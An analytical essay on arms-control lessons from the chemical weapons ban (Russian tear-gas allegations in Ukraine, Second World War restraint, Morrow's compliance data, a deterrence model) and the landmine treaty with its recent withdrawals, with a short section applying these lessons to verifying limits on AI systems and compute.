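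According to Fenbert's *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (2026), the OPCW has confirmed that the investigators' methods met its technical standards. It has not itself named a perpetrator. On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using chemical agents as weapons and asked for the OPCW's own mechanisms to identify those responsible. The United States, which accused Russia in 2024, is not among the signatories listed in Nasz Dziennik's *Ponad 30 państw potępiło Rosję za stosowanie zakazanych środków chemicznych* (2026).

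Russia denies the accusations. Its envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the figure of 14,000 "mythical" and accused Ukraine's backers of hiding Ukrainian use of toxic agents (RIA Novosti, *Спонсоры Киева пытаются скрыть преступления, заявил постпред России в ОЗХО*, 2026). He also claimed that Ukraine's report rests on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). Russia has asked the OPCW to send experts to examine its allegations against Ukraine, under the same provision that Ukraine used (Sputnik, *莫斯科正在与禁化武组织积极开展合作以调查乌方使用有毒物质的情况*, 2026).

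There is strong evidence that someone used CS at the front, and fairly strong evidence that Russian forces did, because some of it comes from the Russian side. The UK delegation to the OPCW (2024) cited footage, presented by a reporter for the state broadcaster Russia Today, of Russian forces dropping a "gas grenade", and the University of Navarra's article mentions a Russian battalion commander who spoke of doing the same in 2023. The total of 14,000 is much less certain, because it is one belligerent's count and the OPCW has tested samples from only a handful of incidents.

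The accusation about chloropicrin is more serious and has less public evidence behind it. Chloropicrin is a choking agent from the First World War that farmers now use to fumigate soil, and it is on Schedule 3. In May 2024 the American government accused Russia of using it (South China Morning Post, *Ukraine war*). In March 2026 Germany's deputy representative to the OPCW told its Executive Council that Dutch and German intelligence agencies had reached the same conclusion. His statement also calls both kinds of use breaches of the Convention (Korczynski (2026), *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*). The three OPCW reports identified CS in their samples, but not chloropicrin.

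#### Why identifying the perpetrators is slow

*Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes several procedures the Convention has for cases like this. Ukraine could formally demand an explanation, which Russia would have to give within ten days, but Russia gave no credible answer when others tried this after an earlier poisoning of Navalny. Another state could request a challenge inspection on Ukrainian territory, but inspectors would need a ceasefire to work at the front. They could instead supervise the sampling from a distance, though Russia would probably object.

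The RUSI paper presents a 2018 decision by member states as more promising. The decision lets a country investigating chemical attacks on its own territory ask the OPCW's director-general for experts to help identify the perpetrators, with no further vote. This would avoid a deadlock among members, although the experts would still depend largely on evidence that Ukraine had collected.

Western governments have imposed sanctions on Russia over the attacks, and in March 2026 *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*, from Ukrinform, reported that Russia had failed for the third time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council. The attacks continued anyway, by Ukraine's count. But neither side has used gas on the scale of 1915, and Russia still denies using an agent that its own police may legally carry. The ban on large-scale use of lethal gas may be holding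 while the rule against tear gas in war breaks down.

### What could carry over to AI

The general-purpose criterion could be useful for AI because it doesn't require negotiators to define what counts as a dangerous model. They could agree to prohibit running hacking agents unless the purpose is permitted and the number of agents is appropriate for it. A security company with 500 clients could justify enough copies of a model to test 500 networks. If it ran 400,000 copies, it would have to explain what the rest were for.

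Declarations by large holders could also work for AI, at least for the computing power needed to run models on a large scale. Chip makers and data centres could both report their transactions, as exporters and importers of chemicals do. Counting national totals would make it harder for a company to avoid the rules by dividing its chips among subsidiaries. A low threshold for declarations and a higher one for inspections would let inspectors concentrate on the largest sites. Managed access might also ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, if technicians could build an AI equivalent of the instrument that reports only whether a listed chemical is present. That would be difficult, since model weights and users' requests are among the most sensitive things a data centre holds.

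The inspectors' stock calculation would not work for AI models. When a factory uses a tonne of thiodiglycol, its stock falls by a tonne, but a company that copies a model still has the original. Inspectors could count the physical chips, but they couldn't tell from a chip what it was used for the week before. As with an autonomous weapon, the operator can also change the software after the inspectors leave.

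Chemicals also leave traces, such as those found in the soil 15 metres from the grenade, but the main trace of an AI system's work at its source is often a log that the operator can delete. The Convention's negotiators could set a 30-tonne threshold for phosgene in 1992 and keep it because the chemical's toxicity has not changed. A threshold measured in chips would need regular revision.

Tear gas is the closest chemical parallel to AI that governments use lawfully at home and might misuse in war. The Convention does not require states to declare how much tear gas they hold, so when states were accused of using it in war, there was no record of normal stocks to check the accusations against. An agreement on AI could avoid that mistake by requiring armies and police forces to declare, before any accusations arise, how much computing power they use for permitted purposes.

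## Reciprocity and military value: why armies withheld gas

During the Second World War, no international inspectors counted chemical weapons, and nothing limited how many a state could hold. According to Bret Devereaux's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (ACOUP), nearly every major power had stocks, typically many tens of thousands of tonnes. Yet Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States did not use gas against each other's armies. If the threat of retaliation was enough to restrain them, states might be able to limit other dangerous capabilities without inspectors.

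### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

The Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in war but let states make and store it. Most governments joined with a reservation that the Protocol would stop binding them toward any power that violated it. Price's *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995) points out that this condition is not in the Protocol. The reservations turned a ban on use into a promise not to use gas first, and the right to hold stocks made the threat of retaliation believable.

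Governments prepared to carry out that threat. In 1942 Britain secretly sent chemical weapons to Australia in case Japan used gas there first, according to The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)*. The United States had pushed for the ban but did not join the Protocol until 1975. It still declared that it would retaliate automatically if the Axis used gas against the Allies, although *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* finds that American conduct sometimes conflicted with this policy.

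### Four explanations for restraint

**Fear of retaliation.** EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a book by Marion Girard Dorsey, says that the Western Allies always intended to use gas only if the enemy did, and that the Axis powers were presumably deterred by knowing the Allies had it. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, finds that fear of retaliation significantly influenced at least the German armed forces. But after the Dunkirk evacuation, Britain's military prepared to use gas against a German landing, and Churchill was willing to contaminate Britain's own beaches. Nobody knows whether Britain would have kept its promise not to use gas first if the Germans had landed.

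**Lack of preparation.** Legro adds that Germany did not have many of its newest agents in a form its forces could deliver. Early victories with ordinary weapons and a growing shortage of raw materials also made gas a lower priority. This explanation is partly connected to the law, since Price cites a German account that gives the legal restraints as one reason gas received so few resources.

Devereaux argues that gas is a poor weapon for armies that rely on rapid movement. Mustard gas stays on the ground and blocks the attacker's own advance. Nerve agents such as sarin disperse faster but are expensive and spoil quickly in storage. Protection is also cheap, since a modern gas mask with filters costs about $270 and a protective suit about $200, compared with about $700 for a soldier's rifle. Masks and suits don't protect against a one-ton explosive bomb, so an army facing well-equipped opponents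 generally does better with explosives.

Devereaux doubts that fear of retaliation mattered much. Several of the states at war were fighting for survival, and they had already bombed cities and murdered civilians. With German troops near Moscow, Stalin would surely have used gas if he had thought it could win the war. This is a good argument against moral restraint as the explanation, but a weaker one against deterrence, because even a ruthless Stalin could have seen that a German reply with gas would cancel any advantage.

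**Stigma.** *The World's Red Line* (Price, 2013) argues that people singled out gas for reasons other than its cruelty. Veterans of the First World War disagreed about whether it was worse than shells or bayonets, and in 1926 the American Legion called it "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". But states had restricted gas shells in 1899, before they became a standard weapon, and after the war people feared that aircraft would drop gas on cities. Governments therefore had to justify any use of gas, even against soldiers, whereas they usually had to justify other weapons only when using them against civilians or the wounded.

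Price also thinks explanations based on gas's low military value go too far. Alden Waitt, a general in the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, considered gas the most promising weapon against Japanese soldiers in caves on the Pacific islands. His service had an interest in promoting gas, but Devereaux's argument about movement matters least for fixed defences like these caves. President Roosevelt strongly opposed using gas. His successor, Truman, seems not to have shared that feeling, and Price wonders whether American restraint would have lasted if the island campaign had gone on for another year or two.

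### Where armies did use gas

Three wars help distinguish between these explanations. Italy used mustard gas on a large scale in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan used gas in China from 1937. Iraq used it against Iran from 1983, first to stop massed infantry attacks and later to clear the way for its own attacks.

Japan's conduct shows most clearly that lack of preparation was not the main obstacle. The Japanese army used gas in China but held back against American and British troops during the same years. Fear of retaliation could explain the difference, since China had no chemical weapons to match Japan's. So could the lower military value of gas against troops with masks, since it does much more harm to soldiers without them. The victims in these wars were generally both poorly protected and poorly able to retaliate, so these cases cannot show which weakness mattered more.

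Devereaux thinks gas is still militarily worthwhile in wars like the one between Iran and Iraq, where the armies lack the equipment or training for rapid movement. Iran sometimes didn't have enough rifles for its men. Iraq's later behaviour also fits this view. In 1991 an American intelligence officer expected the Gulf War to be "chemical probably from the very first hour", but Iraq did not use gas against the coalition, which had protection against it and far greater firepower.

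Price counts scores of wars in which one side had chemical weapons but did not use them, even though the other could not reply in kind. In many of these wars, gas may have had little military value, since a stronger army can often win without it. Stigma may explain others, but foreign governments applied it unevenly. In 1936 Britain reacted to mere suggestions of gas use in the Spanish Civil War by sending diplomats to investigate and warn of the consequences. According to Price, reports that Japan was using gas against the Chinese were ignored. The Reagan administration also played down Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s.

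Fear of retaliation and low military value therefore seem to explain most of the restraint between the great powers, though stigma also contributed through armies' lack of preparation and the views of leaders such as Roosevelt. The stigma probably became stronger afterwards, and past restraint became a reason for further restraint, whatever had caused it. At an American Senate hearing in 1990, someone argued that chemical weapons must be especially bad because even Hitler had not used them, ignoring the gas chambers. Price notes that nobody present knew why Germany had held back on the battlefield.

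### Are breaches answered in kind?

One war cannot show whether retaliation generally enforces the laws of war. Morrow (2009) tested this in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, using the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991.

Morrow divided each war into pairs of enemies and examined nine subjects, including gas, prisoners and the bombing of civilians. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War, for example, is a separate case from Germany's treatment of French prisoners. Researchers searched histories and press reports and scored each side's violations from 1 to 4 for seriousness and from 1 to 4 for frequency. Morrow multiplied the two scores and grouped the results into four levels, from full compliance to noncompliance. Morrow and Jo (2006) describe the scoring rules in *Compliance with the Laws of War*.

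Enemies tended to behave alike. Both sides were at the same level of compliance in 54% of cases and more than one level apart in only 7%. In Morrow's model, after one side's first violation, the other side had almost a five-in-six chance of committing its own within five days and a 95% chance within a month. The two sides responded more strongly to serious violations when both had ratified the relevant treaty.

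Gas had the best record of any subject. The table gives Morrow's counts for five of them, with each pair of enemies counted once.

| Subject | Pairs of enemies | At least one side broke the rules | Both sides did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23 | 9 |
| Bombing from the air | 80 | 60 | 27 |
| War at sea | 50 | 38 | 16 |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 79 | 62 |
| Civilians | 90 | 88 | 79 |

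Morrow attributes the good record on gas partly to central control. Any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner, but soldiers can use gas only if their commanders supply it. A gas attack is therefore stronger evidence of government policy than a murdered prisoner, and fewer unauthorised incidents occur that could set off a cycle of revenge.

By these counts, retaliation often did not happen. In 14 of the 23 pairs where someone broke the rules on chemical or biological weapons, only one side did. Across all subjects, both sides broke the rules in 277 of the 398 pairs where at least one did, or 70%. That is well below the model's estimate of 95%, which leaves out violations without a known date. Even 70% is probably too high, because researchers assumed a side had committed a few violations when they had no evidence about how it treated civilians, prisoners or the wounded.

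Morrow also looked for retaliation across subjects, such as mistreating prisoners in reply to attacks on civilians, and found little sign of it. Of 28 possible links between subjects, five were statistically significant at a loose standard, where chance alone would produce about three, and two of the five ran in the wrong direction for retaliation. This is weak evidence, but it fits the Second World War, in which states destroyed each other's cities without giving up their restraint on gas.

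#### Limits of the evidence

Morrow's main scores cover a whole war, so they don't show the order of individual attacks. The dates of first violations help, but two armies may start shooting prisoners in the same week because the fighting is brutal, not in response to each other. The data also don't separate states that feared retaliation from states that never wanted to use gas, because both appear as full compliance. Morrow counted states as compliant on gas if specialist histories reported no use, and assumed that any state could have built such weapons. Many of the 79 pairs with no reported use may therefore never have faced a real choice about using gas.

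The finding that ratification matters also needs careful interpretation. Among the four subjects where individual soldiers have the least scope for violations, both sides complied fully in 57% of pairs that had ratified the relevant treaty and 37% of pairs in which neither side had. But no state has ever ratified a treaty on aerial bombing, so all 80 bombing pairs are among the 119 pairs in which neither side had ratified. Much of the difference could come from bombing itself. Morrow's fuller analysis compares the subjects separately and still finds an effect. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) found that a state's own ratification improved its conduct only if it was a democracy.

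*Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of the book that grew out of this work, adds that the book covers only wars between states, while civil wars have become more common. Nearly every state has now ratified the main treaties on conduct in war, so ratification is also a weaker sign than it once was of what a government intends to do.

### When the threat of a reply is enough

A repeated game, in which the same two sides make the same choice again and again, shows when a threat of retaliation can support restraint. In each round, perhaps a month of war, each side either uses gas or holds back. The payoffs measure how well a side does in one round:

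- T is the payoff of using gas while the enemy holds back.
- R is the payoff when both hold back.
- P is the payoff when both use gas.

Suppose each side does best when it alone uses gas (payoff T), next best when both hold back (R), and worse when both use gas (P). Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight each side gives the next round relative to this one. It is lower when leaders are impatient or expect the war to end soon. Let q be the chance that the enemy detects a breach in the round when it happens. If the enemy detects it, both sides use gas in every later round.

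A side that always holds back receives R in every round. The total value of those payments is:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A side that cheats once receives T immediately. With probability q it then faces a gas war, worth P / (1 − δ). With probability 1 − q nobody notices, and restraint continues. Cheating is therefore worth:

T + δ[qP + (1 − q)R] / (1 − δ)

Restraint holds if the first total is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

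T − R ≤ δq(R − P) / (1 − δ)

The left side is the immediate gain from cheating, and the right side is the expected loss afterwards. The same condition applies to an army that plans to keep cheating until the enemy catches it.

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.8, the gain from cheating is 2 and the expected loss is 0.8 × q × 2 / 0.2 = 8q, where q is the chance of detection. Restraint holds if 8q is at least 2, so q must be at least 25%. Changing one number at a time gives quite different results.

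| Change to the example | Lowest chance of detection that supports restraint |
|---|---|
| No change | 25% |
| Gas gives no advantage (T = 3) | 0% |
| Gas gives a large advantage (T = 10) | 88% |
| Gas gives a very large advantage (T = 12) | Even certain detection is not enough |
| The future counts for less (δ = 0.5) | 100% |
| A gas war is only slightly worse than restraint (P = 2.5) | 100% |

Devereaux's explanation implies that the great powers gained no more from using gas while the enemy did not (T) than from mutual restraint (R), so they needed no threat to hold back. If T was higher than R, deterrence matters. Soldiers usually notice a large gas attack, so the chance of detection (q) was high, and both sides had the stocks to retaliate.

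Ethiopia could not threaten to retaliate with gas. If the victim cannot retaliate, the attacker keeps receiving T after detection, so T replaces P in the condition. The right side then becomes negative, and restraint fails however good detection is. The game correctly predicts that Italy had nothing to fear from Ethiopian gas, but it would also predict attacks in many of the scores of wars Price mentions, unless gas was of little use there or something else lowered the payoff from using it.

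False alarms weaken restraint as well. Let e be the chance in each round that a side wrongly concludes that an enemy who held back has cheated. The condition becomes:

T − R ≤ δ(q − e)(R − P) / (1 − δ(1 − e))

With e = 0.05 and the original numbers, the chance of detection must be at least 35% instead of 25%, and restraint would collapse after 20 rounds on average even if nobody cheated. The stray German bombs on London in 1940 led to this kind of error.

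A milder reply, such as both sides using gas for three rounds and then returning to restraint, would limit the harm from a false alarm. But cheating would also be punished less, so the lowest chance of detection that could sustain restraint would rise from 25% to 51%, assuming no false alarms.

The game leaves out some things that matter in war. Governments may not know each other's payoffs, and a dictator's interests may differ from the country's. Morrow's theory also suggested that a side close to victory would be especially tempted to cheat, because the enemy would have little time to reply. But among nine serious first violations that came at least a year into a war, none came from a side that was clearly winning. Only one involved gas, Iraq's in 1983, when Iran was gaining ground but Iraq was not close to defeat.

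### Capabilities with high military value

Devereaux concludes that efforts to ban effective weapons will probably never succeed, because great powers give up only what they no longer need. The game supports a weaker version of this claim. Restraint gets harder as T rises but easier as P worsens. Nuclear weapons would give a huge advantage to a side that could use them without a reply, but mutual use would be a catastrophe. With T = 50, P = −100 and the other values unchanged, an 11% chance of detection is enough to sustain restraint.

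The hardest capabilities to limit are those that give a large advantage when only one side uses them and do only moderate damage when both do. A military AI system that finds targets faster might be one. If both armies had it, both would suffer more losses, but perhaps neither would be much worse off than before, so the threat of retaliation would be a weak deterrent. Breaches of a limit would probably also be harder to detect than a gas attack.

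A scale limit could help if the first uses of a capability are the most valuable. Suppose that under a complete ban T = 12, R = 3 and P = 1, so no level of detection can sustain the ban. A cap that allows each army its most important uses might reduce T to 6.5, because breaking a cap adds less than breaking a ban. It might also reduce R to 2.5, because both sides would suffer some attacks. The gain from cheating (T − R) would fall from 9 to 4, and a 67% chance of detection would be enough to sustain the cap. But a cap is harder to check than a ban, so the chance of detection would probably be lower. The advantage disappears for saturation attacks, where the units above the cap may do most of the damage.

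The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to use gas even in retaliation, so Ukraine cannot lawfully respond in kind to the tear gas it accuses Russia of using. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* argues that restraint still depends on mutual expectations even when one side's legal duties no longer depend on the other's conduct. But a state that expects no reply in kind needs another reason to hold back, and other states can provide one by changing the payoffs by other means.

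Condemnation, sanctions or the loss of allies can penalize an attacker. In the basic example, an attacker gains 2 in each round by using gas against a helpless enemy, so these penalties would have to lower its payoff by at least 2 in each round to remove the incentive. Italy and Iraq evidently expected the penalties to be smaller than the gain.

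## Stigma: the ban on anti-personnel landmines

In the 1990s, campaigners tried to make condemnation damaging enough to stop states from using antipersonnel mines, which were cheaper than poison gas and in everyday use. These mines explode when a person steps on them, touches them or comes close, so they can kill a farmer or a child as easily as a soldier, sometimes decades after a war has ended. Armies use them mainly to slow attackers on foot. The threat of retaliation does little to discourage this, because an army that mines the ground in front of its own trenches keeps that protection even if the enemy lays mines too.

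Access controls would have had little chance of working. More than 50 countries have manufactured anti-personnel mines, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), and armed groups make their own versions. The report also describes Ukrainian volunteers who raised money online to make 10,000 mines with the help of 3D printers.

### A treaty without the main users

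Six aid, medical and human rights organisations founded the campaign in October 1992. They had seen what mines did in the countries where they worked, and concluded that only a complete ban would help. Governments were already discussing mines under the UN convention on conventional weapons, to which they added the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995. But those talks needed every state to agree, including the heaviest users of mines. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), they produced only modest new limits.

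In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa, and at the end of the meeting he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Canada worked with the campaigners and with small and middle powers that already agreed with one another, and avoided the UN bodies where a single state could block progress. Negotiators adopted the text in September 1997, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December. It took effect on 1 March 1999, sooner after signature than any other multilateral arms treaty.

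The states with the most mines stayed outside the treaty. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines estimates that Russia has stockpiled 26.5 million mines, Pakistan 6 million, India 4 to 5 million, China under 5 million and the United States 3 million. Egypt and Iran still object that governments negotiated the treaty outside the UN. Under consensus rules, however, the same states could have weakened the text or blocked it. Axworthy's coalition got a strong rule for its members but had to rely on stigma to influence other states.

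### What members must do, and what they have done

Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear them. They may keep some mines for training, and 62 members do. The treaty does not cover mines that only a vehicle sets off. It also permits a mine that a soldier detonates by command, but bans the same device with a tripwire. The treaty completely bans one way of triggering a weapon, so it has the simplicity that helped other complete bans hold.

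The treaty has no inspectors. Governments report on themselves, and since 1999 the campaign's researchers have published an annual check on them, using mostly public information. A member that suspects another can request an explanation through the UN Secretary-General. Thailand did so in July 2025, after mines near the Cambodian border injured several of its soldiers, and accused Cambodian troops of laying them recently. Cambodia replied that the mines were old, but a British specialist judged from photographs that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press story on the 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor, attributes the mine use on that border only to "unconfirmed actors". More than a year after the request, the procedure had led to an exchange of letters but no public finding.

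Members have done best at destroying stocks. By the 2026 edition's count, 94 states have finished destroying theirs, more than 55 million mines in total, and the previous edition named only Greece and Ukraine as still in breach of their deadlines. Clearance has been slower. According to Global Rift, 32 members have cleared every known minefield on their territory, including Croatia, which declared its clearance complete in March 2026. But 26 of the 32 countries that still had a clearance deadline in 2025 had been at work for 20 years or more. Members had hoped to finish by 2025, but Katrin Atkins, one of the campaign's researchers, said the target now seems to be 2030 (UN News, 2025).

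Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) adds that this was 10% more than in 2024 and that about 84% of the victims were civilians. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives at least 1,955 dead and 4,930 injured.

The total is a poor measure of the treaty's success. It includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, as well as from improvised mines, which caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type of device. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 of that year's 6,279 casualties, about a quarter. In 2025, half of the victims were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), neither of which ever joined the treaty. Casualties from factory-made mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, though, which is worrying for the treaty.

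### How stigma should reach outsiders

In theory, stigma affects countries outside the treaty in several ways. Exporters lose customers when most countries ban a weapon, and companies may drop a product that brings bad publicity. An army that fights alongside members has to plan without mines, because the treaty forbids members to help anyone use them. A government that lays mines also has to justify this to states whose goodwill it needs.

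An annual vote in the UN General Assembly shows part of this pressure. In 1997, 142 states voted for the resolution supporting the treaty, none voted against it and 18 abstained. In 2024, 173 voted in favour, 14 abstained and only Russia voted against. More than a dozen states joined the treaty after voting for the resolution several times. India, Pakistan, South Korea and Cuba abstain, but they say they share the treaty's humanitarian aims and stay out because of their particular security needs. However, states can vote in favour without changing their conduct. Myanmar has voted for the resolution since 2022, while its army has laid more and more mines.

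A simple inequality shows which states stigma can restrain. Let V be the military gain that a government expects from mines, and H the harm that the mines would do to its own people and land. Let k be the penalty the government would suffer if every state whose opinion matters to it condemned it, and m the share of those states that would actually do so. The government does without mines if:

V ≤ H + k × m

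Suppose H = 1 and k = 4. A state that expects little from mines (V = 1) gives them up without any pressure. A state with V = 2 gives them up if at least a quarter of the relevant states would condemn it, and a state with V = 4 does so only if at least three-quarters would. At V = 6, even universal condemnation is not enough. Stigma can therefore change the behaviour of states that find the weapon moderately useful, but not of those that believe they need it badly.

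### Did non-members change?

Production fell among non-members too. About 40 countries have stopped making antipersonnel mines, including four that never joined the treaty (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States). The International Campaign to Ban Landmines still lists 12 producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seem to be making or developing mines now. India's army began receiving an order of 700,000 mines in 2021, and South Korea plans to start mass-producing mines scattered by artillery shells around 2030. The other eight (Armenia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Vietnam) are on the list because they have not promised to stop for good. Singapore's only known manufacturer said in 2015 that it had left the business.

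The best evidence for stigma comes from exports. Between 1999 and late 2024, the campaign's researchers never conclusively documented a transfer of antipersonnel mines between states. At least nine countries outside the treaty, including China, India, Pakistan and Russia, had formally suspended exports. Iran probably kept exporting after it said it had stopped, since deminers in Afghanistan found hundreds of Iranian mines date-stamped 1999 and 2000.

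The trade in anti-personnel mines had largely ended before the treaty existed. The United States suspended its exports in October 1992, the month the campaign began. The treaty may still have kept the trade from recovering, partly by making it illegal for most of the world's armies to buy mines. The American suspension lasted until November 2024, when President Biden sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, five days before the treaty's members met for a review conference. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern. The United States announced a second delivery twelve days after the first.

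The estimated fall in non-members' stockpiles overstates the ban's success, because nearly all of it comes from one revised figure. The campaign estimated that non-members held about 160 million mines in 1999 and that they now hold fewer than 50 million. But it put China's stockpile at 110 million until China said in 2014 that it had fewer than five million. The researchers do not know how China arrived at that figure. China may have destroyed 100 million mines or never had them.

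The record on use is mixed. American forces have not laid antipersonnel mines in large numbers since the 1991 Gulf War, but Russia used them in Chechnya from 1999, and India and Pakistan mined their border in 2001 and 2002, when they seemed close to war. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the campaign began reporting. Global Rift credits the stigma for the major holdouts largely avoiding mines for years, but this mainly describes the United States and China, which had no land war on their own borders.

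### Treaty or falling military value?

Perhaps states gave up mines because they had stopped needing them, much as armies that relied on rapid movement had little use for gas. Several armies have said they no longer need mines. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, argued against leaving the treaty because more modern weapons could do the same job. He added that mines do little against mechanised infantry and that soldiers must watch a minefield day and night. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability.

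But the treaty had already forced the armies that held these views to find substitutes. According to the Finnish statement, the forces had adapted their operations to the restrictions. The mines' low military value was therefore partly a result of the ban. Project Ploughshares expects humanitarian bans in general to have this effect.

Military value seems to have influenced which countries joined the ban. The non-members include both Koreas, India and Pakistan, Armenia and Azerbaijan, and Israel and several of its neighbours, all of which have faced an enemy across a land border. But some countries with hostile neighbours did join. Greece and Türkiye are both members, and so are Ethiopia and Eritrea, which fought a border war from 1998 to 2000.

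The treaty's own effect is clearer in how long countries kept to their decisions. The United States, which has not joined, renounced production in 2014, reversed that under President Trump in 2020, renounced it again in 2022 and sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. No member withdrew from the treaty in its first 26 years. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the United States plans for wars that most members never expect to fight, notably in Korea. Still, starting again is much harder for a government that has destroyed its mines, closed its factories and passed a law than for one that has only changed its policy.

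### Russia's mines and its neighbours' withdrawals

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to what the International Campaign to Ban Landmines considers the most widespread use of anti-personnel mines in decades. Russian forces have used at least 13 types, some from Soviet stocks and others with factory marks as recent as 2021, and they lay them by hand, rocket and drone. Ukraine's mine action agency suspects mines or unexploded ammunition on about 132,000 square kilometres, more than a fifth of the country. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres worldwide in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). At that rate, clearing all the suspected land in Ukraine would take about 800 years. Surveys usually find most suspected land to be safe, so the real task is much smaller, but it will still take decades.

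At least 46 countries besides Ukraine have condemned or expressed concern about Russia's use of mines. These statements seem to have had no effect, because Russia was already under heavy sanctions for the invasion and few governments had any further penalty to add for the mines.

On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They argued that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in their weapons. Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April, saying that Finland faced no immediate military threat but that leaving would give it more ways to prepare for changes.

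| State | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect | Announced plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire new stocks |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire new stocks |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Produce mines |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Produce mines |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Produce mines and be able to mine its borders within 48 hours |

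The 48-hour target comes from Prime Minister Donald Tusk, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland plan to make millions of mines.

Campaigners replied that the armies had seen no need to leave. Besides the Latvian and Finnish statements, they could cite the commander of Estonia's forces, Andrus Merilo, who told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that experts had found that defending the country did not currently require withdrawal. His government recommended withdrawal three months later. Mark Hiznay, an editor of Landmine Monitor, warned in Common Dreams that it can take decades to deal with mines after armies have used them. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, rejected the idea that there are "safe"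 mines. More than 80,000 Europeans signed a petition against the withdrawals.

The argument about military need is good but weaker than it looks. Merilo said there was "currently" no need, and a minister can reasonably want a weapon available before the army needs it, especially after watching minefields slow attacks in Ukraine. The argument about harm is stronger. The five countries would lay these mines mostly on their own soil, and their own citizens would have to live with them afterwards. That gives the governments a reason that an invader lacks to map and fence the minefields carefully, though fighting tends to ruin such plans.

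Membership fell to 162, even though Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had recently joined. The UN Secretary-General, the African Group and at least 22 member states expressed concern about the withdrawals, but the campaign described the public reaction as "relatively muted". The five countries, which are allies and trading partners of many of the treaty's strongest supporters, left by the legal route and faced almost no consequences.

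### Ukraine's attempted suspension

Ukraine, unlike Russia, is a member of the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) notes that the Ukrainian government is still investigating reports that its forces used antipersonnel mines around the city of Izium in 2022. Signs of Ukrainian use increased in 2024 and 2025, and the campaign's latest edition lists Ukraine as a user. In July 2025 the government notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the end of the war.

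The treaty has no provision for suspension, so Ukraine invokes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sometimes lets a state suspend a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances". Ukraine argues that when it signed the ban, it was relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines answers that the mine ban applies "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and does not let a state withdraw during an armed conflict. Governments wrote the ban for war, so the outbreak of one can hardly count as an unforeseen change. This reply is convincing. The campaign also claims that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out Ukraine's argument in wartime, but the article provides only that the Convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak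 of hostilities.

The rule against leaving in wartime may have encouraged Ukraine's neighbours to leave the treaty. A withdrawal takes six months, and if the state is at war by then, it must wait for the war to end. A government that thinks it might want mines in a future war therefore has to leave in peacetime, as Ukraine's difficulty had clearly shown. A clause that let a member under attack lay mines temporarily, with public reports on where and how many, might have kept some of the five in the treaty. But nearly every government at war claims to be defending itself, so the clause would also have given such governments an excuse to lay mines.

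### Restraint beside a mass user

Russia's conduct raised V for its neighbours, since they now had a large army to fear and had seen that mines could slow one. The withdrawals could also lower m for the states that remain, because a government feels less shame about a weapon that its allies are buying. How far m falls depends on whose opinion a government cares about. The five exits reduced the share of the world's states in the treaty only from about 85% to 82%, but they included every NATO country on Russia's European border except Norway. Norway may have stayed because it cares more about the wider membership, or because its short Arctic border makes mines less useful.

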